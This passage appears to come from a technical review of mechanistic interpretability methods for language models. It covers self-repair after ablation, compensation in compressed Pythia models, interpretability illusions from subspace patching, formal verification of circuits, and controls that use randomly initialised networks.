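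Later layers were compensating. In one example, after the researchers replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 added much more to the answer's logit than usual. The late MLP layers normally lower the top answer's logit, but they lowered it less after the researchers removed an attention layer that supported the answer. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 developed its backup heads because of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the developers of this model did not use dropout.

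The attention and MLP responses can hide a layer's effect in different ways. Suppose a layer adds 1 point to the answer's score. If a backup adds 1 point only when that layer is missing, the total is 1 point with or without the layer. If a later layer always subtracts whatever the first one adds, the total is 0 points either way. Ablation shows no effect in both cases, but the model has a backup only in the first.

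Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for compensation after the removal of single attention heads, using ordinary text. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct contribution}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, and this amount is the self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, and even for the same head it ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the entire loss on others.

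Some of this repair comes from the model's final normalization step rather than from other components taking over. Before computing the logits, a model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points partly in the same direction as the rest of the vector makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, one head supplies 1 of those points, and removing the head shortens the vector by 5%. The new logit is 9/0.95, or about 9.5, so the logit falls by about half a point instead of a full point. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

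They traced much of the remaining repair to small sets of MLP neurons that normally oppose the head. If a head adds 1 point to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons changed from prompt to prompt. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

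Rushing and Nanda think that searches for circuits can tolerate a good deal of self-repair, because some components matter so much more than others that they still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be missed. This is a particular problem when a loss is spread over many heads, because every component may be borderline.

### Backups and counterweights

A single ablation can't show whether a component switched on because of the damage or was already pulling against the signal that the researcher removed. To distinguish the two, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, changed the signal by degrees. They had four models judge factual statements as true or false, and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers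 set these core neurons to a series of values, using the scale

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

Here $v$ is the value they gave the neuron, $m$ is the midpoint of its activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the original. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron has its original value, at 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at −1 it has its value on the partner statement.

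Common ablations land at arbitrary points on this scale. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives a $\lambda$ of −2, which does more than remove the signal, because it pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. For another pair, with activations of 3 and −1, setting the neuron to zero gives a $\lambda$ of −0.5. Since $\lambda$ starts at 1, the same ablation moves the neuron twice as far on the first prompt as on the second.

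Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the verdict at different values of $\lambda$. For 68 of them, the contribution depended reliably on the core signal and roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights because they oppose the core signal, and oppose it less as it weakens. The other 16 pass the signal on. Lines fitted at $\lambda$ values of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. A component that became active only after the signal was gone would have produced a bend instead of a straight line.

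They conclude that self-repair in general is the release of counterweights. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because they had selected the 81 components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsity. In the indirect object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The other three remain unexplained. The lines hold only within the normal range of activations.

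Components also often oppose each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it. A patch on a single layer can therefore add a contribution that the next layer would partly cancel anyway. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, where researchers first noticed backup heads, so it can't account for all self-repair.

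### Compensation in compressed models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured self-repair in models that they had damaged by compression as well as by ablation. They used indirect object prompts and broke down the fall in the logit difference as

$$\text{fall} = D - R - B - N$$

$D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads have lost. $R$ is the gain from heads that normally lower the right name's score but now lower it less. $B$ is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation.

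In one test they rounded ten heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits, using deliberately crude settings. The heads' contribution to the logit difference fell by 1.70, but the total fell by only 0.54, because the rest of the model compensated for about two-thirds of the loss.

Compensation hid less of the effect of ablation in larger models. In the next experiment, Gupta and colleagues ablated enough heads in each model to remove about 0.8 points of direct contribution to the logit difference. They then repeated the ablation with the outputs of the compensating heads fixed at their pre-ablation values. The table shows the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of the contribution removed, so a negative figure means a rise.

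| Pythia model | No heads frozen | Backup heads frozen | Backup and suppressing heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | −8% | 10% | 91% |
| 1B | −28% | −16% | 103% |
| 1.4B | −4% | 50% | 66% |
| 2.8B | 54% | 148% | 199% |
| 6.9B | 68% | 81% | 109% |
| 12B | 68% | 103% | 120% |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the ablation, while the three largest lost more than half of the missing contribution. One reason is that the larger models had less suppression to release. The suppressing heads removed the equivalent of 25% of the logit difference in the smallest model and only 5% in the largest. The backup heads still helped in the 12B model, since freezing them made the fall about 0.3 points larger.

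Compression gave a similar but less regular result. With more careful rounding of selected heads to 4 bits, the share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest, with some variation in between. When Gupta and colleagues pruned half of all heads, repair declined with model size only when they chose to include many important heads.

A recovery figure can hide damage that other components compensate for. If a researcher restored the ten rounded heads in Pythia-410M, the logit difference would rise by 0.54 and recovery would be 100%, even though the heads' own contribution had fallen by three times that amount. A second round of compression that damaged the compensating components could then cause a surprisingly large drop. Measuring each head's own contribution in the original and compressed models, as Gupta and colleagues did,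 would reveal the hidden damage. However, unlike ordinary compression, their experiments deliberately spared the suppressing heads.

### Finding the backups in a known circuit

Wang and colleagues had already identified the backup heads in the indirect object circuit, so researchers can use it to test whether a method finds components that ablation misses. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small. The logit difference on their prompts fell by only 0.28 from its original value of 2.57. Removing the name movers and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

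Gong and colleagues proved that no score based on the intact model's activations, gradients and single ablations can always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant head. Their solution is to ablate each remaining head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them:

$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without the name movers} - \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with them}$$

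This score ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, the researchers removed other sets of three heads at similar depths, chosen to do similar damage. The figure fell to about 40%, so the result depended on the loss of the name movers in particular rather than on damage in general.

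The term "known circuit" is slightly too strong here, because the list of backups came from an earlier ablation study. A score close to the one that first identified the backups reached 97.1%, so methods do well on this test partly by resembling the original procedure. InterpBench avoids this problem by using networks trained to contain a chosen circuit. Zhang and Wang cite it and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as ways to compare methods for locating components.

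Gong and colleagues' method also requires knowing which heads to remove first. In a compressed model, a researcher could first remove the heads whose own contributions have fallen most. The heads that became more important after the damage would then be the likely backups. Gong and colleagues did not test this.

### A patch that opens an unused pathway

Researchers sometimes copy only one direction within a component's activation, rather than the whole activation, to find where a model represents a particular piece of information. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can mislead.

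Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", and it has no effect on later components. The second is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but a positive value would make the model answer "Mary". The donor activation is (1, 0) and the recipient activation is (−1, 0).

Patching only the first number gives (1, 0), which doesn't change the answer because nothing reads that number. Patching only the second replaces 0 with 0. But a researcher can also patch the diagonal direction, which depends on both numbers equally. This makes the sum of the two numbers match the donor's sum, which is 1, and leaves their difference at the recipient's value of −1:

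$$(-1, 0) \rightarrow (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, so the model answers "Mary". The model never used the diagonal to represent the answer, although the patch makes it seem to. The patch turned a difference that no later part of the model uses into a change in a number that normally never varies. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which the patch activates a dormant pathway.

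MLP layers have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer converts 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron activations have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the indirect object task by training directions to represent the order of the two names. They trained one in the activations of layer 8's MLP, which seemed to play little part in the circuit, and another in the residual stream. They then removed the part of each direction that later computation doesn't use, and patched along what remained.

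| Patched part | Reduction in logit difference | Answers switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the other name on average. Removing the unread part eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's effect. The first row is also a warning sign, because patching one direction within the MLP activations had a large effect even though patching all of those activations had almost none.

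Hase and colleagues had found that fact editing succeeds in many layers where causal tracing shows little effect. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways could explain this. Patching one direction in an MLP layer is roughly equivalent to a rank-one change in its weights, the kind that ROME makes. Such an edit could therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that had never stored the fact.

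### The reply and what remains

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". In their view these patches reveal real facts about how networks represent information, and the test would also reject directions that everyone accepts. They argue this with a small network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden numbers:

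$$h = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third hidden number carries the signal, but patching along the first two together also works. With an input of 1 and a donor input of 5, the hidden numbers become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third number, the accepted direction. After they removed the unread part, the patch raised the output to only 1.8 instead of 5, so that direction failed the test.

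This result depends on the length of the vector that remains. Makelov and colleagues define a patch along a direction using a vector of length 1. Rescaling the remaining vector to that length gives an output of 5, and the accepted direction passes. But the supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction in this network affects its output. Without rescaling, the illusory direction gives 2.6 and does better than the accepted one. The test therefore can't distinguish the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden numbers would swap the directions' roles.

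The objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. The MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues take as a failure to find anything relevant. They also point out that a large relative change in logit difference can have little effect on the answer. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer is practically unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that circuits often combine several components, and that three components with effects this large would together change the answer. In the factual recall experiment, they trained and tested each direction on the same pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to return the donor's answer.

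Wu and colleagues also found that the information about name order was spread across the attention heads of layer 8. A direction trained on any single head's output switched no answers. A direction trained on the two most important heads together switched less than 20% of answers, and one trained on the output of the whole attention layer switched about 48%. A researcher who patched one head at a time would have concluded that no head carried the information.

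A trained direction can bring back an answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Testing the direction on new examples guards against overfitting, and comparing it with a patch of the whole component helps to expose dormant pathways. Copying a whole activation avoids this particular problem because a model actually produced the copied vector. Both groups worked with intact GPT-2 models, but studies that patch selected directions from an original model into an altered one, as Todd and colleagues did, could have the same problem.

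### Activations that no prompt would produce

The dormant pathway is one example of a wider problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* reports that many kinds of intervention produce activations outside the range a network normally reaches. It classes these departures as harmless or pernicious depending on how the rest of the network responds.

Suppose two numbers in an activation are always equal, at (1, 1) on one prompt and (5, 5) on another. Patching only the first number gives (5, 1), which no prompt produces. If the next layer depends only on whether the first number is above 3, the mismatch has no effect. But if another neuron responds to a gap between the two numbers, it will become active for the first time, and the researcher will count its effect as part of the patch's effect.

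The type of ablation affects how far a model moves from its normal state. Rushing and Nanda removed a head from Pythia-160M and looked at the tokens where the head had mattered most. Replacing the head's output with zero shrank the final normalisation factor on all of these tokens. Replacing it with the head's average output shrank the factor on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output on other text did so on 90.66%. They suggest either holding the normalisation factor fixed or avoiding zero ablation.

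In cross-model patching, a vector that is normal for the original model may be unlike anything the compressed model produces. If the patch fails, the compressed model's later layers may be broken, or they may have adapted to slightly different inputs. Adaptation is more likely after further training than after simple rounding, because rounding alone does not let the later layers adjust. Comparing the patched vector with the compressed model's usual activations would show how far apart they are, but only the model's response to the patch can show whether the difference matters.

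### Proving that a circuit matches a network

Researchers usually score a circuit on a limited sample of prompts, with one chosen replacement for everything outside the circuit. Li and Janson found that this choice can change how good the circuit looks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a proof instead of a sample. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network and use verification software to bound the difference between the circuit's outputs and the full network's.

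The proof can cover every input within a set distance of chosen examples. It can also cover every value that the components outside the circuit could take on such inputs, so the result no longer depends on a single replacement value. In the experiments, circuits found by ordinary sampling stopped matching the network after tiny changes.

They also distinguish several meanings of a "minimal" circuit. In their example, a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six components by XOR. Component $v_1$ gives $x_2$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ each give $x_1$, $v_4$ and $v_5$ each give $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6$ always gives 0. The two matching pairs cancel out and $v_6$ has no effect, so the network returns $x_2$.

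| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks the circuit | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | $v_1$ |

The second row shows that testing one component at a time can mislead. Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone gives the wrong output, so both look essential, but removing both leaves the output correct because they only cancel each other. Even subset-minimality doesn't make a circuit unique. Five circuits in this network satisfy it, and one of them, $v_1$, shares no component with the other four.

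The stronger guarantees take a lot of computation, because the number of proofs needed to find a locally minimal circuit can grow with the square of the number of components. Hadad and colleagues tested their method on image-recognition networks commonly used in verification research, not on language models. Their guarantees cover changes to inputs and activations but not to weights, so a compressed or fine-tuned copy would need new proofs. Proving the same circuit faithful in both a model and its damaged copy would be strong evidence that the damage had left the mechanism in place.

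### Explanations of random networks

An analysis can also find structure where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a version of BERT, an older language model, that had random weights and so had learned nothing about film reviews. When the network processed 300 sentences from such reviews, many of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual threshold of statistical significance. A simple classifier trained on the activations also did better than chance.

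Chance explains the correlations. At a 5% threshold, testing 200 unrelated quantities will produce about ten false positives, and a standard correction for multiple tests removes most of them. The classifier succeeds because even random weights preserve some information about the words in a sentence, which it can learn to use. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network computes sentiment.

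The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on a version of the network with randomised weights and check whether the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. For classifiers trained on activations, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise only some layers or use a partly trained copy, depending on the explanation they want to rule out. According to the paper, the closest existing practice is the set of hypothesis tests that Shi and colleagues proposed for circuits in 2024.

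Patching results need the same comparison. Copying the whole final vector gives full recovery even in a network with random weights, so that part of a patching map is not evidence of what the network has learned. A random network can expose this kind of error, but it never had an ability that could be lost, so other controls are better for studies of damaged models. Matched random noise is a better control for where damage appears, and a model that never learned the material is a better control for whether a patch has supplied the answer.
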